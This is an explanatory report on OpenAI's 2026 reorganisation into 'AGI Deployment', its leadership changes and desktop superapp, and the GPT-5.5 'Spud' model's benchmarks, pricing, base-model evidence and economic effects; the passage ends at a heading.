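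*OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the new division would include all of OpenAI's products and business operations. When Simo started work that August, OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees, and Heath (2025), in *The power shift inside OpenAI*, expected her to oversee most of them. Her direct reports would probably include Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and the heads of marketing, policy, legal affairs and human resources. Altman told Heath, "I can't run four companies," and said OpenAI had become a consumer technology company, an infrastructure project, a research lab and a collection of newer ventures.

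The division of work looked much the same after the renaming. In April, Hinchliffe (2026) wrote in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI* that Simo oversaw much of the core business while Altman focused on research and compute. Simo's work had grown during her first year to include advertising in ChatGPT, a health product and the purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show, but these all fit the original description of Applications. The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* called AGI Deployment "newly created", which is misleading because The Decoder had reported in March that OpenAI was renaming an existing organization.

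OpenAI made a more substantial change five days before the renaming. On March 19, it announced that Brockman would temporarily oversee an overhaul of its products and related organizational changes, while Simo would lead the sales team, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Plans Desktop 'superapp' To Streamline User Experience* (2026). Simo therefore already shared control of product when she received the grander title, which weakens The AI Daily Brief's inference that the March 24 changes put her in control.

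### Why "AGI Deployment"?

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained the name. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) linked it to a shift in the company's focus toward building AGI and robotics and putting more of its capabilities into a single app. Reuters did not attribute that explanation to anyone at OpenAI.

Brockman came closest to explaining the name in his April interview with Kantrowitz, although Kantrowitz did not ask about it. He distinguished developing the technology from working to "deploy" it, and said OpenAI's planned app should let people experience "the power of AGI — the generality". He was referring to the ability of one kind of model to handle speech, images, code and ordinary text. In that sense, AGI deployment means getting OpenAI's general-purpose models into use, which is close to what Altman had said Applications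 was for.

Critics wrote little about the new name. Simo's first title had drawn more comment. According to Futurism's *More Time to Compute*, the technology writer and AI skeptic Ed Zitron thought the 2025 arrangement made it sound as though Altman was stepping down. The obvious objection to the new name is that it implies OpenAI had AGI ready to deploy, which Brockman did not claim. When Kantrowitz asked whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had been achieved, Brockman said he was "basically like 70-80% there". He expected AGI within the next couple of years.

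The name therefore implied more than OpenAI's own president was willing to say, and Altman introduced it while the company was raising money and preparing for a stock listing. It is reasonable to suspect some marketing, but he introduced the name in a message to staff, and no published evidence shows that he chose it to impress investors.

### What OpenAI means by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman's personal definition is easier to meet. He told Kantrowitz that AGI would still be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than others, but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He also admitted that where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than of science.

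AGI also had a financial meaning in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer. The original "AGI clause" would have ended the companies' exclusive arrangement if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the clause's history on his blog, also covered a reported definition under which AGI meant systems able to generate $100 billion in profit. That definition depended on how much profit a system could generate, not on whether it was more capable than people at most jobs.

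OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI said the new terms required it to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an expert panel verified that AGI had been achieved. On February 27, 2026, the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. These terms were in force when Altman announced the new name.

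Renaming a department did not amount to declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. The company had made no such declaration, which would have been a major event, and there is no sign that a panel considered the question. The press report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent. If that applied to all revenue, which was $2 billion a month in March, the payments were worth about $400 million a month.

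Five weeks after the renaming, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and AGI. Under terms announced on April 27, OpenAI will pay the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but this did not affect what it owed Microsoft.

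### The superapp

The organization's main project in March was a desktop "superapp" combining ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. Simo told employees that the company had spread its efforts across "too many apps and stacks" (a stack is the layers of software beneath a product), and that this had slowed it down and hurt quality. TechSpot, citing CNBC, reported that she also told a staff meeting that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward uses that make people more productive.

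OpenAI planned to extend Codex to office work other than programming first, then add ChatGPT and Atlas, according to MacRumors (2026). The mobile version of ChatGPT would not change.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that unifying the technology beneath the app was more important than the app itself. An AI agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model information, lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses and was merging them into one. The system could then remember a user's conversations in both chat and Codex, and developers could adapt it to finance or law with a small add-on.

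Codex was a sensible starting point because its harness could already work with spreadsheets and documents. But non-programmers ran into setup errors that only a developer would understand. Brockman expected OpenAI to ship the complete version in pieces "over the next couple of months".

OpenAI released the main piece, ChatGPT Work, on July 9, 16 weeks after confirming the plan. ChatGPT Work is an agent that can spend hours on a project using a person's files and apps and produce finished documents, presentations or websites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), people who had the Codex app could update it as usual, and it would become the new ChatGPT desktop app, with Chat, Work and Codex side by side. OpenAI renamed the old desktop app ChatGPT Classic.

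The new desktop app had its own browser, and OpenAI began winding down Atlas, its separate browser, with a target date of August 9, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. The release went beyond the March plan by making ChatGPT Work available on the web and on phones too.

The Decoder suggested in March that Spud might be the superapp's foundation, but by July OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.6, and used that instead. The US government had asked OpenAI in June to delay GPT-5.6 over national security concerns, and this may have delayed the app too. Reuters' *OpenAI unveils long-awaited "super app" as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* (2026) described ChatGPT Work as a direct answer to Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had launched about six months earlier, in January.

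There was already demand for the superapp. At the launch, OpenAI reported that more than 5 million people used Codex every week, up from 2 million in March, and that more than 1 million used it for work outside software development. These figures are for Codex, which came before ChatGPT Work, so they do not show whether the superapp succeeded. OpenAI called the release a "first step".

### Brockman takes over product

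Simo was absent for most of the project. On April 3, ten days after the renaming, she told staff she was taking several weeks of medical leave for a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate and blood flow. Axios reported that Brockman would run the product organization in her absence. Friar, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser would divide the business side among themselves.

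The same memo moved Lightcap out of the chief operating officer's job. He would report to Altman and work on special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. Dresser took over most of his old duties. Within two weeks of being renamed, AGI Deployment had lost its leader, and several executives were sharing the work Simo had overseen.

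Brockman's temporary control of product strategy became official in May. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* cited a memo, obtained by Wired, in which Brockman wrote that the company was consolidating its product work to "win across both consumer and enterprise". OpenAI merged ChatGPT, Codex and the API into one core product team, as The Key Executives reported, and put Thibault Sottiaux, who ran Codex, in charge. Unlike the renaming in March, the merger changed how the product organization functioned. OpenAI said that Simo had worked on the restructuring and would return.

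On July 9, the day ChatGPT Work came out, Simo announced that her recovery would take much longer than she had expected and that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to the job. Bloomberg reported on an internal memo that split her responsibilities among Brockman, Friar and Kwon, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. For Brockman, this mostly confirmed an existing arrangement. He already led the Scaling group, which had received the security teams in March, so since April he had been in charge of both releasing products and protecting the company's systems.

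Two more commercial leaders left in August. Lightcap announced his departure, and a few days later OpenAI replaced Dresser, who had been in the job for less than a year, with Dali Rajic. Rajic was formerly president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Several people responsible for safety and ethics left around the same time.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Brockman was building a leadership team he hoped would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic among business customers. One anonymous source called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That description does not fit Simo, whose reasons were medical, and the source may have had an interest in presenting the exits as planned. Brockman was more polite in public, writing that Dresser had led the revenue organization through "a formative period" and that the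 way OpenAI deployed its technology was changing rapidly.

The name "AGI Deployment" seems to have faded after Simo stepped down. It had never fully caught on. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) still called her the chief of applications. Fortune (2026) mentioned the newer title on August 14, but only as the job Simo had left. OpenAI does not appear to have given anyone else the title or announced a new name for the organization, and it is unclear whether staff still use "AGI Deployment" in late 2026.

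## What did Spud turn out to be?

Spud was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23, 2026, 30 days after Altman's message to staff. The model was much better than GPT-5.4 at some long and difficult tasks and barely better at others.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) does not use the codename, but two outlets that spoke to Greg Brockman identified Spud as GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) followed a press briefing he gave, and Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026) described that day's interview with him as a discussion of "GPT-5.5, also known as Spud".

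Paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got the model first. OpenAI held back the developer version because it wanted different safeguards for it. The delay lasted one day, and GPT-5.5 entered the API on April 24, though The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* had called the delay meaningful for business customers. OpenAI did not make a separate coding version. Romain Huet of OpenAI explained that the company had already unified Codex and its main model in GPT-5.4 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

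Thirty days is a short time to turn a new base model into a product. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before release, and Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had tested it for several weeks, so a usable version probably existed by early April. OpenAI may have rushed the post-training, but more likely pretraining had ended some time before Altman told staff about it.

### What OpenAI had promised

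Brockman gave the fullest description of Spud before its release. He told Kantrowitz that it contained "maybe two years worth of research" and would solve much harder problems, follow instructions better and pick up more from context. He also mentioned "big model smell", industry slang for the impression that a larger model understands a request without much explanation.

Denise Dresser's April memo to staff focused more on business customers. According to The Decoder, she called Spud an "important step in the intelligence foundation for the next generation of work". She wrote that early customers had noticed stronger reasoning, a better understanding of intentions and dependencies, and more reliable results in production.

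Neither named a benchmark or a target score, so almost any improvement would have met these promises. The published tests are a better guide to how much the model improved.

### Benchmark scores

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 and with its main competitors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic had released its model only a week earlier. These are some of the results:

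| Benchmark | The task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out complex jobs by typing commands to a computer | 82.7% | 75.1% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Expert-SWE | Finish programming work that takes a person about 20 hours (OpenAI's internal test) | 73.1% | 68.5% | not given | not given |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix real problems reported in software projects | 58.6% | 57.7% | 64.3% | 54.2% |
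| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer's ordinary programs | 78.7% | 75.0% | 78.0% | not given |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 35.4% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 85.0% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| MRCR v2, longest texts | Find the right one of eight similar passages in up to a million tokens | 74.0% | 36.6% | 32.2% | not given |
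| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer expert questions from many academic fields | 41.4% | 39.8% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The largest gain was in handling very long texts, where GPT-5.5 doubled its predecessor's score. This matters for agents that work with a large codebase or hundreds of pages of documents at once. On Terminal-Bench, the share of failed tasks fell from 24.9% to 17.3%, a drop of almost a third. The score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 8 percentage points, but the test has only about 50 problems, so that means about four more solved.

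Other scores hardly changed. GPT-5.5 improved by less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro and stayed well behind Claude. On MMMU Pro, which tests reasoning about images, it scored 81.2% without tools, the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, the version that uses extra compute, scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro's 58.7%.

OpenAI's announcement made GPT-5.5's lead over competitors look wider than it was. In the table at the top, standard GPT-5.5 led on seven of the eight benchmarks that had scores for Claude or Gemini. In the full tables at the end, it led on 13 of 24. The top table left out SWE-Bench Pro, and the main text gave GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% without mentioning Claude's 64.3%. OpenAI also ran its models at their highest reasoning setting in a research environment, and noted that results in ChatGPT could differ slightly.

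The announcement included praise from early users selected by OpenAI. The most informative came from Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every. Shipper had spent days trying to fix a fault in a newly launched app before asking one of his best engineers to rewrite part of it. He later gave the broken version to both models to see whether they would produce a similar rewrite, and only GPT-5.5 did. This was a single case, but unlike most testimonials it compared the two models on the same problem, with a known good answer.

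### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Handy (2026) reported in *Model Drop* on release day that GPT-5.5 had taken the lead by three points, breaking a tie for first place among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The same company found a serious weakness using its AA-Omniscience test, which asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, the highest accuracy recorded on the test at the time. But of the questions it did not get right, it answered 86% wrongly instead of declining. This "hallucination rate" was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would get 57 right, answer about 37 wrongly and decline about 6. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, from DeepLearning.AI, also reported the model's leading scores and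 its trouble recognizing the limits of its knowledge.

This was a poor outcome given Dresser's promise of more reliable results. An agent writing software can often find a mistake by running the program, but a wrong fact in a legal or financial summary may go unnoticed.

According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 Pro achieved the highest score yet on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and standard GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 Pro. Beating GPT-5.4 Pro is stronger evidence of progress than a narrow lead over Claude, because GPT-5.4 Pro cost six times as much per token as GPT-5.5. The site interpreted the result as a sign that OpenAI was getting more intelligence from each unit of compute, but the index cannot confirm this because it does not measure compute.

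### Price and speed

GPT-5.5 cost developers $5 per million tokens they sent to the model and $30 per million tokens it generated, twice the price of GPT-5.4. The Pro version's prices stayed at $30 and $180.

The company justified the increase partly by saying that GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens. Handy put the saving at about 40% of output tokens per Codex task, which does not fully offset a doubled price. If GPT-5.4 used 10,000 output tokens on a task, they would cost 15 cents. GPT-5.5 would use 6,000, costing 18 cents. The Next Web reported that OpenAI expected most work to cost less in total, but OpenAI promised only better results with fewer tokens in its announcement. A customer could still save money if GPT-5.5 succeeded on the first attempt where GPT-5.4 needed two.

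GPT-5.5 generated each token as quickly as GPT-5.4 did, so a task that needed 40% fewer tokens also finished sooner. Codex users could pay 2.5 times as much for a mode that ran 1.5 times faster. The context window was 400,000 tokens in Codex and 1 million in the API, half of what rumors in March had claimed.

### Improving its own serving software

Larger models are usually slower to run. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 fast by designing it together with the Nvidia systems that trained and served it, and by using AI to improve the software on those systems.

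One improvement changed how software divides users' requests among a chip's computing cores. A chip runs many requests at once, some short and some very long. OpenAI had been splitting them into a fixed number of pieces, which worked well for some mixtures of traffic and badly for others. Codex analyzed several weeks of real traffic and wrote new rules that adjust the split to suit the incoming requests. OpenAI reported that this made token generation more than 20% faster.

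The company summed this up by writing that "the model helped improve the infrastructure that serves it". This self-improvement was limited, since the new rules made GPT-5.5 faster to run but left its weights, and so its abilities, unchanged. OpenAI also credited the traffic analysis to Codex without specifying which model Codex was using. Even so, a speedup of a fifth across a service with hundreds of millions of users is very valuable to a company short of chips.

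### The Ramsey number proof

OpenAI's most striking example of scientific work was a proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some kind of order is unavoidable. At a party of six people, there must be either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. A party of five can avoid both, so the Ramsey number R(3, 3) is 6. In general, R(*s*, *t*) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either *s* mutual acquaintances or *t* mutual strangers.

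Exact values are extremely hard to find, so mathematicians often study how the numbers grow as *s* or *t* increases. The new proof was about this growth in the "off-diagonal" case, where *s* and *t* differ. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, later confirmed it.

The proof is correct, but it is less clear how much GPT-5.5 contributed. OpenAI wrote both that the model "helped discover" the proof and that the model "found" it. OpenAI used an internal version in a custom harness, so ChatGPT subscribers might not have been able to repeat the result. Still, producing a new argument in a well-studied area of mathematics went well beyond what earlier chatbots were known for, and it fits Brockman's prediction that Spud would solve harder problems.

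### A new foundation or a modest step?

"Very strong model" was a fair description of GPT-5.5 by the standards of April 2026, and the model arrived about when Altman had said it would. Few if any competitors had a better overall record, though Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, at 83.1% against 81.8%.

The size of the improvement over GPT-5.4 is harder to judge. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, noted that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 and treated it as part of a move toward continuous, incremental updates. Handy thought it looked more like an improvement in post-training and serving than a new base model. He noted that it kept the GPT-5 family's structure, with several variants and adjustable levels of reasoning. OpenAI called GPT-5.5 "an incremental but important step" in a passage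 about cybersecurity.

Brockman described Spud to reporters as "a new class of intelligence", but he had warned Kantrowitz that the first release would be only "an early version of what we have coming". According to tokenfeed, he called it "a beginning point" at the launch. Tokenfeed also relayed a theory that GPT-5.5 would serve as the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had for OpenAI's earlier ones.

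These views are compatible. OpenAI had been refining the GPT-5 models for months, while GPT-5.5 was the first product of a different pretraining run. A new base model that immediately outperforms a well-tuned older one may have considerable room to improve. Handy's observations concern how OpenAI packages and runs its models, and a company can easily put a new base model into an existing product line. Brockman described Spud as a new base, and OpenAI told European regulators that it had not built GPT-5.5 from an earlier model. Those statements are more direct evidence of the model's origin.

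The Next Web went further and called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which would make it the first in 14 months. The outlet named no source. TechForge (2026) made nearly the same claim six days later, but may have been repeating The Next Web. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the claim.

### Evidence from the base models

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies compare their models by how well the base model predicts text. It included OpenAI's own record, which bears on what Spud turned out to be.

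The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averaging the results gives the score:

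log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(correct token)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A score of 0.91 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%. Pachocki associated a score of about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 47%, with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics. Small differences in score can therefore accompany large differences in ability.

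The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, drew three conclusions from OpenAI's chart that are relevant to Spud:

- GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.
- GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5.
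- The recent improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3, before GPT-5.5.

The long plateau may be what Pachocki meant in April when he told reporters that the previous two years of progress had been "surprisingly slow". The plateau also makes it plausible that OpenAI had gone a long time without a successful new base model. But the improvement in GPT-5.3 complicates The Next Web's claim. We can't tell from the chart alone whether OpenAI trained another new base before Spud or continued training an old one, which would improve the score without being a full retraining.

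The similarity to GPT-4.5 suggests that Spud's base model was no better at predicting text than the best earlier models. Its advantage may have been that OpenAI could afford to train a base of that quality with extensive reinforcement learning and then serve it to a mass market. As far as is known, the company never released a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5.

Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at the independent evaluator METR, analyzed the same record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. GPT-5.5 therefore came early in a rapid improvement but did not start it. These rates are uncertain because OpenAI measured all 13 models on a small sample of its own code, and changes in how models divide text into tokens can affect the scores.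 The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement, which thezvi considered possible but unlikely.

### The models that followed

GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best widely available model for 11 weeks. On June 26, the company began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in three sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna) and made them generally available on July 9. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Terra, the middle size, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. In July, a developer could therefore get roughly Spud's abilities for what GPT-5.4 had cost in April.

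Sol, the largest, cost the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI called it "a step function better". After reading the system card, thezvi agreed in *GPT-5.6* but still ranked it below Claude Mythos. ndurner reported in *GPT 5.6 release* that Sol hallucinated less than GPT-5.5, while Terra and Luna hallucinated more. OpenAI had therefore reduced Spud's most obvious weakness only in its most expensive model.

GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. On November 18, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller GPT-6.2 Sol appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Brockman had told Kantrowitz in the spring that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models" that year, and the forecast has held up well.

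It is only partly known whether these models share Spud's base. OpenAI's disclosures to European regulators also cover later models in GPT-5.5's line, which implies that the company expected to build more models on that work. GPT-5.6 is the most likely to share the base because it came out two months later and Sol's unchanged price would fit a model of similar size, but neither fact proves that it does.

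The loss record makes it very unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra uses Spud's base unchanged. Two products built on the same base should have the same log-perplexity, because post-training does not affect a base model's score. But on the trend that Cotra and Denain fitted, a model released in November would score about 0.09 lower than one released in April, a larger improvement than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it pretrained a new base or trained Spud's base much further.

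## Did the model accelerate the economy, and were things moving faster than expected?

The evidence supports Altman's remark about the pace of AI much better than his forecast about the economy. By the day he wrote to staff, AI models had passed at least one milestone that a fairly bullish forecaster had predicted for the end of 2026. No published study appears to isolate an effect of GPT-5.5 on national output, and one model's effect is probably too small to find in official statistics. This lack of evidence does not refute the forecast, because Altman said only that the model "can" accelerate the economy.

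### What accelerating the economy would mean

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour. AI would affect GDP mainly through output per hour, which is called labor productivity. Economists also track total factor productivity, which compares output with labor and capital combined.

An economy accelerates when its growth rate rises, and a useful tool may raise it only for a while. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and a new tool lets the same people produce 1% more once everyone uses it. If adoption takes two years, growth rises to about 2.5% for those two years and then returns to 2%. A lasting acceleration needs a steady supply of better tools, or tools that speed up research. The published fragments of Altman's message do not make clear whether he meant a temporary or a lasting acceleration.

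Spud's effect on the economy would be hard to isolate. It would have to be measured against an economy that lacked GPT-5.5 but had everything else, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI made a better model generally available 11 weeks later, and many companies take longer than that to reorganize their work around a new tool. Building data centers also adds to GDP whether or not the models in them make anyone more productive, so fast growth during an AI boom is weak evidence that the models raise productivity.

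### What GDPval measures

OpenAI's most direct evidence that GPT-5.5 can do valuable work is the model's score on GDPval, a test the company introduced in September 2025. The test, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose occupations that account for a large share of wages and consist mainly of knowledge work, such as law, financial management and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task includes a request and some reference files, and calls for a finished product such as a legal brief, spreadsheet or set of slides. An expert needs about seven hours to complete one.

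Another expert in the same occupation grades each task by comparing the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and judging which is better or whether they tie. The "wins or ties" score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is rated better or equally good. OpenAI reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

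GPT-5.5 therefore lost to the human professional in only about 15 of every 100 comparisons. This is impressive, but it does not mean that the model could do 85% of the jobs, or 85% of the work in any of them. OpenAI describes the tasks as "well-specified". Someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files. In an ordinary job, that preparation can take much of the time, and so can responding to feedback, which the test leaves out because the model gets one attempt. The score also counts a clumsy slide and a contract with a disastrous error as equal losses, although the error could cost more than many good contracts save.

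The gain over GPT-5.4 was only 1.9 percentage points, equal to about four of the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below both standard models. Its extra compute should not make it worse at professional work, so differences of two or three points on this test probably mean little. GDPval is good evidence that AI could do valuable office work by spring 2026, but it gives little reason to credit Spud in particular.

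### How large could the effect be?

Economists have a standard way to turn savings on individual tasks into an estimate for the whole economy. They multiply three numbers:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × labor cost saved on those tasks × labor's share of costs

The best-known version is the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by their economic importance, but that using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed that AI would cut labor costs on those tasks by 27%, the average from two experiments with early AI tools, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%). Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks.

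The high case below uses the same formula with more generous inputs. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) estimated that language models with suitable software around them could significantly speed up 47% to 56% of US work tasks. The high case uses the 47% figure, assumes that businesses use AI for all of those tasks, and applies the larger saving from the writing experiment.

| | Low case | High case |
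|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 4.6% | 47% |
| Labor cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53% | 53% |
| Total gain in productivity | 0.66% | 10% |
| Gain per year if it takes ten years | 0.07% | about 1% |

The two results differ by a factor of 15, and most of the difference comes from how widely businesses use AI. The high case would be a historic acceleration, since US productivity has typically grown by 1% to 2% a year. But both cases estimate the effect of AI as a whole, compared with having none.

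GDPval allows a rough estimate of what Spud added. Suppose an expert spends an hour checking the model's work on a seven-hour task, and redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's version is worse than a professional's. With GPT-5.4, which lost 17.0% of comparisons, the expert would need an average of 1 + 0.170 × 7 = 2.19 hours. With GPT-5.5, which lost 15.1%, the expert would need 2.06 hours. Either model saves almost five hours, and GPT-5.5 saves about eight minutes more than GPT-5.4, or 1.9% of the seven hours.

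With a saving of 1.9% per task, the formula gives a gain of about 0.05% for the low share of tasks and 0.5% for the high share. In a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is between $14 billion and $140 billion a year. Even the low figure would be a remarkable return on one model, but it would be too small to detect in national statistics. The estimate could easily be too low, because GPT-5.5 improved more on very long documents and complex command-line work than on GDPval. It could also be too high, because real tasks are messier than those in GDPval and many businesses had not yet adopted GPT-5.4.

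### Productivity statistics and company revenue

Official productivity figures are too noisy to reveal effects of this size. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour fell in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at an annual rate of around 5% in the third. That swing is more than ten times the high estimate for Spud, and it happened before the model existed. The bureau also revises its figures repeatedly. If productivity grew quickly after April 2026, economists would still need to know which businesses used the model, and how much more those businesses produced, before they could attribute any of the growth to it.

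AI companies' revenue is easier to measure. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. That equals about a third of 1% of US GDP, although many customers are abroad. Todd argued in an earlier article that prices are more likely to understate than overstate the value customers receive, because competition from free models keeps prices down. This is plausible for established uses, but some customers are still experimenting and may stop paying if the benefits do not appear.

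That earlier article, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration reflects a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the average rises as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company speeds up. For example, if a third of the revenue grows tenfold and the rest 3.5-fold, the total grows 5.7-fold, but if half grows tenfold, the total grows 6.8-fold. The faster growth in early 2026 also came before Spud's release and owed more to Anthropic than to OpenAI.

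### Studies of people at work

Field studies come closer to measuring productivity, but the best ones predate GPT-5.5. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer data suggested recent models do speed developers up. It also concluded that its trial design no longer worked well, partly because many developers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they find the tools useful, but makes the size of the benefit harder to measure.

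The gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 trial is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own examples. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, the company reported that its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages) and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. It also reported that an employee on the sales side saved 5 to 10 hours a week by automating business reports. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, estimated that his team would have needed months to produce a report that GPT-5.5 Pro generated from a gene-expression dataset. The tasks are real and the savings may well be too, but OpenAI chose the examples, had no comparison group, and didn't specify which model Codex used for the tax work.

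Counting output has problems too. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, but estimated that productivity rose about fourfold. Neither number directly measures economic growth, since more code is valuable only if it does something people need.

### Employment

If AI were already changing the economy on a large scale, the effects might show up in hiring, especially of young people, whose work often consists of routine tasks that AI can do.

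*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The Stanford study used records from ADP, which processes payroll for many US employers.

Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew, so the study did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. Employers may be adjusting by hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have.

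The study compares more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so a job market that is weak for all beginners would not easily explain this result. However, exposed occupations such as programming grew unusually fast during the pandemic, and some of the decline since then could be a correction.

The study does not directly test Altman's forecast, since it came out before Spud and the decline it measured began in late 2022. Employment is also a poor measure of output, because a company that hires fewer juniors may be producing more with fewer people or just cutting costs. The findings are consistent with AI beginning to change small parts of the economy, but they are not evidence of a general acceleration.

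### Was pretraining speeding up?

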